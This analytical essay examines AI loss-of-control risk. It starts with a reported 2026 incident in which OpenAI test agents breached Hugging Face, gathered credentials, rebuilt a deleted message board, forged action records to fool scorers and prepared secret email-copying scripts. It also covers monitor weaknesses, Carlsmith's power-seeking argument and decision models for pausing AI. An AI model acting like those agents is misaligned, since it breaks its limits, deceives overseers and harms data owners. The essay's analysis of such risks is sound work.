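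California sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's claim that OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 loss-of-control incidents but made only 27 public. No court has tested the claim, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. OpenAI replied, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

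### What recovery depended on

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

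OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it was not running such monitors on these tests. If the company is right, catching the agents in time required no new invention. But this kind of monitoring relies on agents writing down what they are doing, as these did. Some noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on anyway.

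People also had to be able to stop the agents. Luck seems to have helped, because a large share of the agents' runs ended together around the start of 12 July, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. OpenAI began stopping the remaining tests on 19 July, which it could do because the agents were running on its own computers.

The agents showed little interest in their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that could wreck their own runs, because the results might help the others. Their projects were harder to get rid of than the agents themselves. One agent gave its notes to a successor, which then organised hundreds of others. When OpenAI rebuilt an internal system in early July, it unknowingly erased the agents' message board, but the agents had a new one by 8 July.

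The damage was also limited. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests, and it reported no effect on other customers' models or data. But even a small incident may do some permanent harm, because a company can replace a stolen password but can't make people forget private data they have read.

Finally, OpenAI had to be willing to change course. It lost research time by doing so, but could accept that loss because nobody outside the company depended on the model it deactivated.

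### Which conditions would fail first

Detection is probably the weakest of these conditions. METR found false records of the agents' actions in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. The ones it noticed were small, obvious tests that the agents meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. But a person reading the transcript would also have seen the false record, and METR could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries. In October METR and Redwood reported that an earlier review had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked this.

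Insiders also claim that some unreleased models give misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, according to an Axios report cited in Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. One researcher, quoted in HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem*, expects many current safeguards to become useless once models are smarter than people. These claims deserve less weight than METR's findings. Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026) points out that they rest largely on unnamed sources, with no comparable measurements of how well developers can control successive models.

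If detection fails, people may soon lose the ability to stop an AI. An AI that had secretly taken over a company's monitoring could keep using that company's computers while the staff trained its successors. It might also copy itself to machines the company doesn't control, in which case shutting down the original would not stop the copies.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* explains why this differs from an ordinary accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas an AI that seeks power would work against the people trying to contain it. The July agents did some of this when they rebuilt their message board, but they did it to pass a test and showed no sign of wanting to keep power afterwards.

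A company's willingness to change course depends more on money and competition than on how capable AI becomes. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed training one recent model to strengthen safety and was prepared to hold back releases at a cost to its business. That is encouraging, but such delays get more expensive as rivals catch up and customers come to rely on the product.

### What would make a loss permanent

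A disaster can be enormous without being irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define three outcomes that would be:

- **Extinction:** every living human has died.
- **Irreversible collapse of civilisation:** some people may survive, but humanity has permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation.
- **Permanent disempowerment:** humanity has lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, and any realistic way to regain it. People may still be alive and even prosperous.

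Humanity can recover without rebuilding the world as it was. A catastrophe that killed billions would not count as existential by these definitions if the survivors could found new institutions and still decide their own future.

Sienicki and Sienicki break the path from an AI failure to such an outcome into five steps: the failure has effects in the real world, these effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and efforts to preserve or restore what matters fail too. Each step needs its own evidence. An argument that extinction would follow also has to explain why nobody survives or adapts, although people live in very different places and conditions.

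The July attack had real effects and began to spread, with the agents moving from Hugging Face to OpenAI's own network. Intervention then stopped it, so the attack is good evidence for the early steps but almost no evidence about whether people could recover from a catastrophe they had failed to stop.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument covers the whole path from building powerful AI to permanent loss. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and argues that AI could cause one by 2070 if six things are true:

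1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how gaining power would affect them.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
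5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith thinks capable planners will tend to seek power because it helps with almost any goal. Some of the July agents behaved this way. OpenAI found that they stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. But this happened in an internal test with reduced safeguards, and the damage was far less than a trillion dollars. The attack makes the fourth premise more believable but doesn't show that it is true.

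No incident can establish the sixth premise, because it is partly a judgement of value. Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment imposed on people by systems they have lost control of, and he does not assume that humans should always keep power. Someone could accept that such disempowerment would be permanent and still deny that it was a catastrophe, if they thought highly enough of what the AIs would do.

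### Losing control slowly

Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a gradual route to disempowerment that need not begin with an attack, in which people hand more and more important decisions to AI, lose the ability to influence the results, and eventually have no realistic way to take the decisions back.

Handing work over to AI does not by itself make failure impossible to undo. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but its staff can still reject the code or use another system. The danger comes when people still have the right to refuse AI but can no longer manage without it. For example, a bank may still be allowed to switch off its AI, but if its staff no longer know how to process payments without it, payments would stop.

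This kind of loss can happen under either a fast or a slow takeoff, though a slow one gives dependence more time to build up. The loss may also produce no obvious incident to learn from, because each transfer of authority could be sensible and each system could work as intended.

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a United Nations scientific panel uses "loss of control" for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI. The term therefore covers temporary losses as well as permanent ones. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says such events are already happening, and cites the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. He is right by the panel's definition, but OpenAI regained control of its infrastructure.

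Sienicki and Sienicki suggest comparing two quantities over time, how much AI systems can do and how well people can monitor and restrain them:

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

They call *G* the capability–control gap. It grows whenever capability rises faster than control. They admit that neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can yet calculate the gap. A growing gap would not prove that control was inadequate, because safeguards might still have plenty of margin. A constant gap could also already be too large.

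### What the incidents predict

OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot". On a hopeful reading, AI failures will come roughly in order of size, so people can learn from the small ones before a fatal one. If so, we should see developers detect each new kind of failure sooner, stop it faster and suffer less damage, even as their models improve.

There is some evidence that developers learn from such failures. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs of trouble in late May, but the company did not understand them until July. In September, even by California's account, it detected the escape within minutes. OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Developers also have plenty of failures to learn from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent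 root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results.

The record since July is only partly reassuring, though. The September escape happened after OpenAI had strengthened its security. California alleges that the training run continued for two hours after the company detected the escape, so detection seems to have improved more than the response.

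A gloomier reading is that people learn only from failures they can see, and these come from AI that doesn't hide its behaviour or hides it badly. If more capable AIs pretended to be benevolent, as Yudkowsky and colleagues warned, visible incidents could become rarer as models improved, while the risk of an irreversible failure increased.

This makes a falling number of incidents hard to interpret, because it would be expected under both readings. Even a single case can be ambiguous. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. Developers found the problem before it did any harm, as the optimists would hope. But the agent had still prepared to act in secret, and OpenAI was not sure why.

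Researchers could test this better by planting concealed misbehaviour in increasingly capable models and measuring how much of it the monitors catch. If developers are learning to control models as fast as the models improve, that share should hold steady or rise; otherwise, it should fall. Even a good result would leave some doubt, since a very capable AI might hide its misbehaviour in ways the researchers had not thought of.

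The recoveries of 2026 count against the idea that the first serious failure must be the last, but for now I would not put much weight on them as evidence about superintelligence. The agents left a readable record of their reasoning, ran on computers that OpenAI could shut down, and pursued little beyond a better test score. An AI that people could not correct would probably differ from them in at least one of these ways.

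Under Carlsmith's argument, the same incident can raise or lower the estimated risk. He assigns each of six premises a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true, so the overall probability is their product. If, for illustration, each premise is 60% likely, the product is about 4.7%, close to the 5% that Carlsmith estimated in 2021 before raising his figure to more than 10% the following year. If the incidents persuade someone that harmful power-seeking by deployed AI is 90% likely instead of 60%, the product rises to 7%. But if they also lead developers to halve the chance that such power-seeking ends in permanent disempowerment, from 60% to 30%, it falls to 3.5%.

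## Bostrom's 2003 calculation of delay against permanent loss

People can lift a ban on advanced AI, but they may lose something for every year they keep it. The best-known attempt to measure such a loss is Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which is about technology in general. Bostrom estimated what humanity loses for each year it delays settling space. He concluded that the loss is enormous but does not justify hurrying if that makes permanent failure even slightly more likely.

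### The lives lost to each second of delay

Bostrom estimates how many people an advanced civilisation could have supported with the energy that stars give off. He considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, and takes it to hold about 10<sup>13</sup> (ten trillion) stars.

His low figure assumes that people remain biological and that an average star could support ten billion of them. The supercluster could then hold 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time. If each lives for about a century, a century of delay means 10<sup>23</sup> fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay means more than ten trillion fewer lives, over a thousand times Earth's present population.

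The high figure assumes that people could live as computer simulations. Bostrom uses published estimates that a planet-sized computer could get 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second out of a star and that a human brain performs about 10<sup>17</sup>. Dividing these gives 10<sup>25</sup> minds per star and 10<sup>38</sup> in the supercluster, or roughly 10<sup>29</sup> lives lost per second of delay. Nobody has built such a computer, but Bostrom argues that researchers have made a strong case that it is feasible. He is less happy with a still higher estimate of 10<sup>46</sup> lives per century because it assumes that people could use all the lost energy, which no known technology comes close to doing.

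Both figures assume that the missing lives would have been worth living and that it is a loss when a good life never happens. If so, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity, which seems to support developing technology as fast as possible.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom rejects that conclusion because humanity might never settle space at all. Suppose that the settled future would last *T* years and produce the same value, *v*, in each of them. A delay of *D* years costs *Dv*. Raising the chance of getting that future by Δ gains Δ*Tv*. The two are equal when

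*D* = Δ*T*.

If the future lasts a billion years, one percentage point of extra safety is worth a delay of 0.01 × 1,000,000,000, or ten million years. Bostrom says "over 10 million" because galaxies last for billions of years. The result depends on the length of the future but not on the value *v*, which cancels out. His low and high estimates therefore give the same result, even though they are 15 orders of magnitude apart. The table uses the lifespans that Ord gives in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* for a typical species and for a habitable Earth.

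| Length of the future | Delay worth one percentage point of safety |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 10 years |
| 1 million years (a typical species) | 10,000 years |
| 1 billion years (the Earth stays habitable) | 10 million years |

Ord gets a similar result without assuming that every year is equally good. If everything in humanity's future happens *D* years later, but an outside event such as the Sun burning out still ends that future on the same date, humanity gains *D* years at today's level of value and loses *D* years at the final level. The net loss is roughly (*v*<sub>end</sub> − *v*<sub>now</sub>)*D*, which doesn't grow with the length of the future, while the benefit of avoiding extinction does.

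If humanity would instead have ended itself with some technology, the delay may postpone that end too. In that case nothing is lost, and humanity gains *D* more years like the present. But in Ord's calculation, all progress is delayed by the same amount, while a pause in AI alone would change the order in which technologies arrive.

By this calculation, delaying advanced AI by a hundred years would lose only one ten-millionth of a billion-year future. Never building it could lose nearly all of that future, if people need advanced AI to settle space. By Bostrom's low estimate, the supercluster could hold ten trillion times as many people as an Earth of ten billion. His definition of existential risk also covers anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential, so a comfortable civilisation that never left the Earth might count as a catastrophe.

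The calculation quantifies the earlier distinction between "not yet" and "never", but it doesn't establish what a future run by unaligned AI would be worth. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that writers often use the phrase "astronomical waste" for the value lost through extinction, although Bostrom meant the value lost through delay.

### What can go wrong during the wait

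Waiting ten million years for one percentage point of safety is worthwhile only if humanity is safe while it waits. If background risk is 0.1% a year, each year of delay destroys a thousandth of the expected future, or a million years out of a billion, while the delay itself uses up just one. A percentage point of safety is then worth about ten years of waiting. Almost all the expected loss from delay comes from the background risk, so the size of that risk matters far more than the number of stars.

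*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* separates two kinds of danger. State risks, such as asteroids and nuclear war, build up for as long as humanity remains exposed to them. Step risks come from a single event, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Ord's published estimates of the state risks add up to about 0.003% a year. The paper's guess is that a year of alignment research would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point, some 300 times the yearly state risk. On those numbers, a thousand-year delay would add only about 3% in total state risk.

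The paper gives more weight to the risks from other new technologies. On Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers, including unforeseen ones, add up to a risk of about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. Spread evenly, that is about 0.08% a year. An aligned superintelligence that arrived first might help people get through these dangers, which is a reason to hurry. People could also slow down the other dangerous technologies, though that would take a lot of cooperation.

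Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, go further and argue that faster progress usually makes long-term survival more likely. In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends on the level of technology. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a risk of 0.5% a year. If it gets through in 20 years, the chance of disaster is about 9.5%. If it moves at half the speed and takes 40 years, the chance is about 18%. If it stops partway, the yearly risk never ends and disaster is eventually certain.

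This is a good argument against stopping all technology, but a weaker one against delaying AI. It applies when all technologies speed up or slow down together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that changing the pace of only some can have the opposite effect. They also consider risks that come from a particular act, such as a dangerous experiment. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, its timing doesn't change the total risk, but never doing it lowers that total. Launching a superintelligence looks more like such an experiment, and the case for waiting is that research can make it safer first.

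### Binder's model of when to launch

Binder's 2021 model can also be used to work out how long to wait. It is the source of the earlier point that any gamble beats never building if background risk never falls below some fixed level. In the model, humanity can build superintelligence whenever it chooses. If the system is aligned, it ends all other dangers and humanity achieves its potential; otherwise, humanity goes extinct. The only aim is to maximise the chance of the good outcome.

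Let *h* be the background risk per year and *p*(*t*) the chance that the transition fails if people launch after *t* years. (In the break-even formula, *p* was the chance of success.) Humanity survives the wait with probability e<sup>−*ht*</sup>, so the chance of the good outcome is

*W*(*t*) = e<sup>−*ht*</sup>(1 − *p*(*t*)).

The same *t* maximises *W* and its logarithm, −*ht* + ln(1 − *p*(*t*)). Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives

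−*p*′(*t*)/(1 − *p*(*t*)) = *h*.

The left side is the proportional rate per year at which waiting slightly longer raises the chance of a successful launch. The right side is the yearly chance of dying before the launch. Humanity should keep waiting while the left side is larger.

Now suppose that the transition risk starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and shrinks at a constant rate *r*, so that *p*(*t*) = *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. The condition becomes *rp*/(1 − *p*) = *h*, and the risk at which to launch is

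*p* = *h*/(*r* + *h*).

As an illustration, let *p* start at 20% and fall by 5% of its current value each year, with *h* at 0.1% a year. Nobody has measured any of these numbers. Humanity should launch when *p* reaches 0.001/0.051, or about 2%, which takes ln(0.2/0.0196)/0.05, or about 46, years. Waiting that long raises the chance of the good outcome from 80%, for an immediate launch, to 93.6%.

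| Background risk per year | Best wait | Transition risk at launch | Chance of the good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (roughly nature alone) | 184 years | 0.002% | 99.98% |
| 0.003% | 116 years | 0.06% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 46 years | 2.0% | 93.6% |
| 0.5% | 16 years | 9.1% | 84.0% |
| 1% | 4 years | 16.7% | 80.3% |
| 1.25% or more | none | 20% | 80% |

At the lower background risks, making *h* ten times smaller adds about 46 years to the wait. If the background risk is 1.25% a year or more, it is already so high that humanity should immediately accept a one-in-five chance of extinction.

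The answer depends less on *h* than the first column might suggest, because the chance of success changes fairly little near its peak. With *h* at 0.1%, that chance is 92.7% after a 30-year wait and 93.2% after 60 years. Launching at once would be better only if the wait exceeded about 223 years. The best wait also depends on the starting risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a 15% chance of catastrophe in its model of a race between states. Using that figure here would shorten the best wait from 46 years to 41. A starting risk of 5% would shorten it to 19 years, and 50% would lengthen it to 65.

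Binder worries that the people who decide will use a different background risk, *h*. A government may care mostly about its own survival, or that of its ideals, and those are in more danger than the species. If it puts its own background risk at 1% a year, then according to the table it should launch once the transition risk falls to 16.7%, while humanity as a whole should wait until it falls to 2%. A new safety technique can then do harm. If it cuts the transition risk from 30% to 15%, a government that would have waited now launches, although humanity would have been better off waiting for the risk to fall much further.

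### Discounting and population ethics

This calculation gives a good year in the distant future the same weight as a good year now. Economists usually give later benefits less weight. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life a thousand years away counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today, and an endless future is worth no more than about a hundred present years.

Bostrom says that his estimate of the waste could tolerate some discounting. A long wait for AI can't tolerate much. In Binder's formula, a 1% discount rate has the same effect as another percentage point of background risk, and it cuts the best wait in the illustration from 46 years to about two. (The formula ignores whatever value people's lives have in the meantime.)

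Ord replies by examining the reasons for discounting. One is that an extra dollar matters less to people who will be richer, but this is a reason to discount money, not wellbeing. Another is that a future benefit may never arrive, but a model can include that risk directly, as Binder's does. The remaining reason is simply a preference for good things to happen sooner. People may have this preference about their own lives, but Ord cites evidence that they are roughly indifferent about when benefits reach others, such as future generations. This seems to me a sound reply to discounting lives by when they are lived. Someone who still discounts at 1% should conclude that waiting decades for safer AI is a mistake, at least with the numbers used here.

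The person-affecting view, which counts only people alive now, also lowers the stakes. If none of them will live to see space settled, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom considers that loss comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it is very important but doesn't override everything else. If some people alive today could live long enough to benefit from space settlement, speed also matters, because others will die during the wait.

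Giving all future people the same reduced weight doesn't change Bostrom's exchange rate, because the weight, like *v*, multiplies the loss from delay and the benefit of safety equally. The rate changes when the interests of present people, who can't wait ten million years, make up a large part of the total.

### Effects that last millions of years

Some critics deny that anyone can predict what a present choice will do over millions of years. Most effects do seem to fade. A law or an invention that looks important now may make no difference in a few centuries, because someone else would have introduced it anyway or later generations will replace it.

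Ord accepts that many effects fade over time, but thinks existential catastrophes are an exception. They could happen in our lifetimes, and we could prevent them, but we could not recover from them. We don't need a detailed forecast to predict that an extinct species will still be extinct in a million years.

It is harder to predict that humanity will last a million years if it survives this century. *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward*, an account of a challenge to Bostrom's kind of argument, explains that if the danger is high and stays high, people who survive one disaster will probably die in another before long. If the risk of extinction stays at 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last about another thousand years, so preventing a disaster now is worth a thousand years at most, not a billion. The best wait in Binder's formula would stay the same, because the shorter future lowers the value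 of every launch date in the same proportion, but choosing it correctly would matter much less.

The stakes are therefore astronomical only if the danger is temporary. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give one reason to think it is: as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so a sensible government spends more on safety. Their model shows that risk could rise for a while and then fall towards zero, but it relies on governments making good choices. Binder assumes that an aligned superintelligence ends the danger. Anyone who accepts that assumption has equally strong reasons to wait for alignment and to avoid waiting for ever.

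### When a pause fails

A pause only helps if people use it to make AI safer. In the illustration, if research reduced the transition risk by less than about 0.4% a year in relative terms, background risk would outweigh the gain and launching immediately would be better. Even if research makes progress, other changes could raise the risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* warns that computer chips could keep getting cheaper during a delay, until small groups without safety teams could afford to build a superintelligence.

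Waiting is also more dangerous if people have already built risky AI. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the last 18 months of development, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top experts at nearly all intellectual work. A pause stops people from taking the next step, but the existing systems keep running and could still escape control. A month of pause lowers the total risk only if

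*mA* > *w*,

where *A* is the accumulated risk still ahead, *m* is the share of it that a month's research removes, and *w* is the monthly risk from the AI that already exists. If the research achieves nothing, *m* is zero and the pause just adds danger.

In Gan's scenario, with safety research continuing at its usual share of computing power, a one-month pause helps most at the start and does harm from about month 16. By then the existing AI is dangerous and little of the risk can still be prevented. Month 16 isn't a forecast. Gan takes many of the inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, while surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. The basic point that a pause works better before AI becomes dangerous than after doesn't depend on those numbers.

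Rivals may also cut a pause short. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country stopped, its closest rival would catch up in about a year. In the illustration, a one-year wait raises the chance of the good outcome from 80% to 80.9%. By Bostrom's exchange rate, that gain would be worth millions of years of delay, but 80.9% is far below the 93.6% that humanity could have by waiting 46 years.

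A pause could also fail by never ending, perhaps because the institutions that enforce it remain after the reasons for it are gone. In the illustration, if never building AI is worth 0 on a scale where aligned AI is worth 1, a 46-year pause is still better than an immediate launch as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below about 14.5%. If never building AI is worth 0.3, that limit rises to about 21%. A fixed end date might reduce the chance of a permanent halt, but it could also force a launch before anyone knows how to align the system.

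## Soares's 2022 ranking of futures and the question of other civilisations

The loss from a permanent pause depends on how good the future could be without advanced AI. Nate Soares, who now calls for a global ban together with Yudkowsky, addressed this question in a 2022 essay with Rob Bensinger, *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*. He argues that building unaligned superintelligence and never building superintelligence would each be a catastrophe.

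### Four futures and seven grades

Soares compares four futures, listed here from best to worst in his view:

- **Humans with aligned superintelligence:** people have learned to aim it at whatever they would ideally want.
- **Humans who never build superintelligence:** they also never greatly enhance their own intelligence.
- **Aliens with superintelligence:** a random alien species that solved its own alignment problem arrives tomorrow and takes over.
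- **Misaligned AI:** people build a superintelligence that does not aim at what they would ideally want.

He suspects the value drops by a large factor at each step. He also sorts outcomes into seven grades and gives odds for each. The table shows his odds for humans who never build superintelligence, converted to percentages and assuming no aliens conquer them.

| Grade | Meaning | Chance |
|---|---|---|
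| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling all reachable space with splendid human civilisations | 68% |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than that but no worse than empty space, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% |
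| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than empty space | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | under 0.5% |

Soares calls his numbers "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff". They don't come from a model, and he gives them only because they are more informative than words like "unlikely".

Soares expects misaligned AI to produce Unconscious Meh by default. The AI would kill everyone and fill the reachable universe with something worthless, such as tiny molecular squiggles. He gives Strong Dystopia almost no chance in any of the four futures, because that outcome would require something that actively worked against human values.

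One reader objected that the ranking is true by definition, since "misaligned" means bad and "aligned" means good. Another replied that a misaligned AI is any AI that permanently takes control and does something other than exactly what people wanted. The outcome might be close to what they wanted or wildly different, so how good it would be is still an open question. The objection is stronger against the top of the ranking, where Soares assumes that people have solved every problem in aiming the AI at what they would ideally want, which is more than alignment usually means.

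### Why he thinks never building would be a catastrophe

Soares's main reason is that deciding what to do with the universe is hard, and human minds, which can hold fewer than ten things in working memory, are not very good at it. People could do some of what a superintelligence would do, but slowly and only if they avoided a permanent dictatorship. He is fairly optimistic about this, provided that groups who dislike their society can always leave and start another.

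His other reason is that a humanity without superintelligence would probably be overrun eventually. He puts the odds of this at 4:1, with a 50% chance that evolved aliens take over and a 30% chance that an alien species' misaligned AI does. The remaining 20% is the chance that humans keep control of their part of the universe.

Soares infers from humans' early appearance that aliens exist. If life rarely evolves, an intelligent species could appear at any point in the long period when the universe allows it. If life evolves easily, expanding civilisations soon take all the space and prevent new species from arising, so every intelligent species finds that it came early. Soares thinks humans appeared within roughly a billion years of the first opportunity, and he treats this as weak-to-moderate evidence for a crowded universe. But intelligent life could perhaps have evolved on Earth 100 million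 years sooner, and no aliens took the planet in that time, so he expects the nearest ones to be more than 100 million light-years away.

A reader replied that if humans won't meet another civilisation for hundreds of millions of years, they have plenty of time to reach the limits of technology without AI. Another commenter answered that humans would reach only the limits of what human brains can invent, and that people piloting drones would lose to a superintelligence steering countless tiny machines at once.

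That may be right about a battle, but there might not be one. Soares doubts that a civilisation spread over many galaxies could be destroyed using few resources, at least when both sides have the best possible technology, and he expects such civilisations to trade. If defence is easy enough, humanity might survive even with somewhat worse technology, though the 4:1 odds are based on the assumption that it usually would not.

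### What his numbers imply for the asymmetry

Soares says that giving up superintelligence forever would make the future orders of magnitude worse. His odds allow a rough check. A 14% chance of getting at least 95% of the potential value is worth at least 13% of that value. Multiplying by the 20% chance that nobody overruns humanity leaves 2.6% of the potential value. So even if every other outcome is worth nothing on balance, the loss is at most a factor of about 38, which is huge but less than two orders of magnitude.

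Even if other civilisations exist, Soares's ranking still makes building misaligned AI worse than never building superintelligence. If humanity never builds it, humanity may keep control, which Soares rates far above misaligned AI. It may instead lose to evolved aliens, which he also rates above misaligned AI on average, or to an alien species' misaligned AI, which is presumably about as bad as losing to humanity's own.

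If never building is worth 0.026 and misaligned AI is worth 0, the break-even probability is 2.6%. Someone who had to choose between building now and never building should then build even if the chance of alignment were 3%. Soares doesn't recommend this gamble, because he thinks humanity can wait and build later. If waiting led to a launch with a 50% chance of success, the value of not building now would be about 0.5, and the break-even probability would rise to about 50%. Bostrom's calculation suggested that a few centuries of delay would put very little of the universe out of reach.

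### Surviving without AI and dying without it

People often conflate two alternatives to unaligned AI. "Not building it" normally means that humanity survives without advanced AI, but discussions of existential risk also compare an AI takeover with extinction from another cause, such as an engineered pandemic. An unaligned AI could be worse than survival without advanced AI but no worse than extinction from another cause.

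If the universe is otherwise empty and the AI's future is worthless, a takeover that kills everyone and a pandemic that kills everyone lead to equally bad futures. The forum post *Alien colonization of Earth's impact the the relative importance of reducing different existential risks* argues that the takeover would be worse if other civilisations exist. After a pandemic, aliens might eventually settle the region that humans would have used and do something worthwhile with it, but after a takeover they probably could not, because the AI would keep the resources for itself.

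In the post's illustration, each civilisation has a hundred galaxies around it and can also reach its neighbours' galaxies. If a biological disaster wipes out humanity, a neighbour can take over our hundred galaxies. If a rogue AI takes them first, it turns them into paperclips or something equally useless. An unaligned AI that settles space would therefore be worse than a lifeless Earth.

The same reasoning applies if humanity survives but never leaves Earth. It would use almost none of the available space, and other civilisations could still use the rest.

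### How much space others would take

The strength of this argument depends on how much of the space would ever be reached by aliens. Lukas Finnveden (2019) estimated this in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, using the observations that no alien civilisation has reached our galaxy and that we exist.

Our existence is evidence about how common civilisations like ours are, according to a principle called the self-indication assumption. Under this principle, people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers who might have existed, which favours hypotheses with more observers like them. If two hypotheses start out equally likely, but civilisations like ours are ten billion times as common under the first as under the second, the first becomes ten billion times as likely as the second.

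We have seen no other civilisations, which limits how common they can be. Finnveden calculates that about 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> Earth-like planets could have produced a civilisation early enough and near enough to have reached us by now. If each had a one in 10<sup>15</sup> chance of doing so, we should expect about 17 arrivals, and the chance of seeing none would be around 3 in 100 million. At his median estimate of 3.9 × 10<sup>−17</sup>, we should expect about 0.7 arrivals, and the chance of seeing none is about even. Together, the two observations leave a fairly narrow range, in which civilisations are about as common as they can be without our having noticed any.

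Finnveden then simulated civilisations spreading at 80% of the speed of light until about 60 billion years after the Big Bang, when few new planets form. In the simulation, when settlers from Earth arrive, other civilisations already hold on average 95% of the space the settlers can reach. If humans had never come, others would eventually have reached 64% of the remaining 5%, and 36% would have stayed empty. In his summary, he puts the split at about 70 to 30.

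Finnveden's 64% figure ranges from roughly 50% to 80% as he changes his assumptions. When a commenter doubted the exact numbers, Finnveden agreed that he had little confidence in some of them, but was much more willing to believe that the share lies between 30% and 95%.

### The factor of three

A comment under the post on alien colonization uses the 70–30 split to compare human extinction with the expansion of an unaligned AI. Let human settlement of all the space at stake be worth 1, and suppose that alien settlement is just as good. If humanity dies out, aliens eventually settle 70% of that space, so the outcome is worth 0.7 and preventing extinction gains 0.3. If an unaligned AI takes all the space and does nothing of value with it, the outcome is worth 0 and preventing it gains 1. Preventing the AI's expansion is therefore 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as valuable as preventing extinction.

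More generally, let *c* be the share that others would eventually reach, *x* the value of alien settlement and *u* the value of the AI's. Extinction leaves *cx* and the AI leaves *u*, so the ratio is

(1 − *u*)/(1 − *cx*).

The AI's expansion is worse than a lifeless Earth whenever *u* is less than *cx*. The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from *c* = 0.7, *x* = 1 and *u* = 0.

| Changed assumption | Gain from preventing extinction | Gain from preventing the AI's expansion | Ratio |
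|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Others would reach 30% of the space | 0.70 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Others would reach 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Others would reach 95% | 0.05 | 1 | 20 |
| Alien settlement is half as good as ours | 0.65 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Alien settlement is worth nothing | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Alien settlement is as bad as ours is good | 1.70 | 1 | 0.6 |
| The AI's expansion is worth 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.3 |
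| The AI's expansion is as bad as ours is good | 0.30 | 2 | 6.7 |

The ratio compares the disasters on the assumption that each is fully prevented and that humanity then settles space well. The post concludes that people should put more effort into reducing the risk from AI, but that conclusion also depends on how likely each disaster is and how easy it is to prevent.

### Whether alien settlement would be any good

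The post briefly argues that aliens would share some human values. People enjoy fun and learning because these helped their ancestors survive, and aliens may have evolved under similar pressures.

Soares agrees that evolved creatures probably have more in common with humans than a misaligned AI would. Evolution favours whatever persists and multiplies over generations, whereas he expects developers to train AI for whatever makes it smart as quickly as possible. He also thinks aliens are more likely than AIs to be conscious, though he gives odds of only 1:2 or 1:3 that many advanced alien species are. But similarity can also make things worse, because a conscious species that cares about other minds might want to hurt them, while a machine that makes squiggles is indifferent to them.

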